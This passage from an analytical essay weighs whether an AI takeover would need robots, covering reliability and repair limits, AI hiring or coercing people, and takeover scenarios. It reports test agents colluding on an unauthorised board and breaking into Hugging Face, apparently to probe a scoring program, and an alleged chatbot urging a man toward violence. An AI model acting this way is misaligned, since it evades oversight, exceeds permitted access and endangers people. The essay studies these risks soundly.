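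Lee is also concerned about repairs, which the table does not account for. If makers build 80,000 humanoids a year and each works for two years, at most 160,000 can be working at once. If each breaks down for good after a week, the limit is about 1,500. He points to Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years before the debate. The company has grown, but the robots have not spread that far, which he attributes partly to reliability, repairs and thin profits.

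Current robots' abilities support Lee's view. PAISI reports that robot models typically succeed at 80 to 90 per cent of tasks in controlled tests. A repair of 20 such tasks in a row would succeed about 12 per cent of the time at the higher rate and 1 per cent at the lower. A robot could retry some failed tasks, but not if it had dropped the part. Better AI could raise these rates quickly, as Cotra expects, but it would not by itself make robot parts such as elbow joints last longer.

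Lee's other objection concerns unwritten knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her first reply is stronger, because an AI that relied on trial and error would have to keep its existing chips and power supply running in the meantime.

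An AI might also try to build the robots in secret. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests that it could build underground, perhaps in around a year, but that the infrastructure would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy. Growing from a thousandth of that size in one year would mean doubling about every five weeks. The article says that hiding the infrastructure could be difficult, but this seems to understate the problem, because it would use as much power as the rest of the world.

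### Acting through people

Other writers argue that an AI could take over long before it had enough robots. In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky says the danger doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence, because AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people would tend to die as a side effect of an indifferent AI using the world's resources. Using resources on that scale requires machines, so this describes a late stage and doesn't explain how the AI would reach it.

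Yudkowsky's essay *A List of Lethalities* (2022) describes one route, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades an unsuspecting person to mix the proteins, which assemble into microscopic factories. If that were possible, the number of robots would hardly matter. Nobody has built such a factory, and Lee doubts that even a very capable AI could invent radically new technology so quickly. Cotra is less willing to rule it out.

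Cotra cites *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), as an example of an AI that manipulates or coerces people into providing the infrastructure it needs. In the scenario's darker ending, the AI kills people only after robots have built a large economy. The scenario therefore implies that an AI needs robots before it can do without people, but not that people are safe until then.

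Cotra also thinks both that an AI would have to be self-sufficient before it could survive killing everyone, and that it might take over while still depending on people for physical work. If so, a shortage of robots would be a much greater obstacle to extinction than to takeover.

An AI with enough money might not need threats to get people to work for it. A power station worker gets paid by a company and usually has no reason to ask who, or what, chose the company's strategy. Being able to refuse to work protects people only if they know whom they are working for and can act together. However, the AI would first have to get the money and open accounts, and Bengio and colleagues still counted identity checks as an obstacle in February 2026.

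The number of people an AI needs also affects whether it could keep its role secret. Cotra suggests that a thousand unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces might eventually be enough, with robots doing the rest. Lee thinks the AI would need tens of millions, because mines, forests and cables are spread across the world and someone has to be there when a robot fails. With that many people involved, the secret would not last, so the AI would have to rule openly.

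Lee hopes people would not put up with that. Dictators have ruled tens of millions of unwilling people for decades, but they relied on human soldiers and police who could change sides. Armed robots would remove that weakness, a point Alt and colleagues make about coups. An AI might therefore need robots to guard people well before it had enough robots to replace them.

There is little evidence on whether an AI can get people to do serious harm. PAISI describes a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini told a man to stage a "catastrophic accident" at a storage unit at Miami airport and destroy a truck. He went there, but gave up when the truck didn't arrive. The allegation is unproven and concerns one person who had talked with the chatbot at length. If true, it shows that a chatbot can send somebody to a real place with a violent plan, but also that the plan may fail for a trivial reason. PAISI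 thinks that using people would still be easier for frontier AI systems than using robots.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An AI can also do harm without robots or recruits. In July 2026, AI agents (language models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

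This is stronger evidence about real-world behaviour than the laboratory studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed, because the agents attacked a real company. It doesn't show that the agents were seeking power, and a hacking test encourages break-ins. But it does show that limiting access, as Stix and colleagues advise, works only if agents can't get around the limits.

China's manufacturers together would take about three days to build 700 humanoids. Somebody would then have to ship the robots to the target and charge them, and a crowd of them would be easy to notice. OpenAI could start another 700 agents whenever it had spare computers, and the agents could reach a company on another continent over the internet.

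Software can also be harder to notice than robots. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. But once it knew, it could cut them off from computers it controlled. If 700 robots no longer obeyed a remote stop, people would have to find and disable each one.

Agents with these skills might also break into a robot maker's servers. The Shark vacuum flaw seemed to expose hundreds of thousands of devices at once. The number of robots that already accept remote commands therefore matters more in a sudden attack than the number an AI could build. An AI could use hijacked vacuums to film people's homes and cars to kill people, but it could not use either to mine quartz or repair a chip plant. The cars would also stop within a day or so if people refused to charge them.
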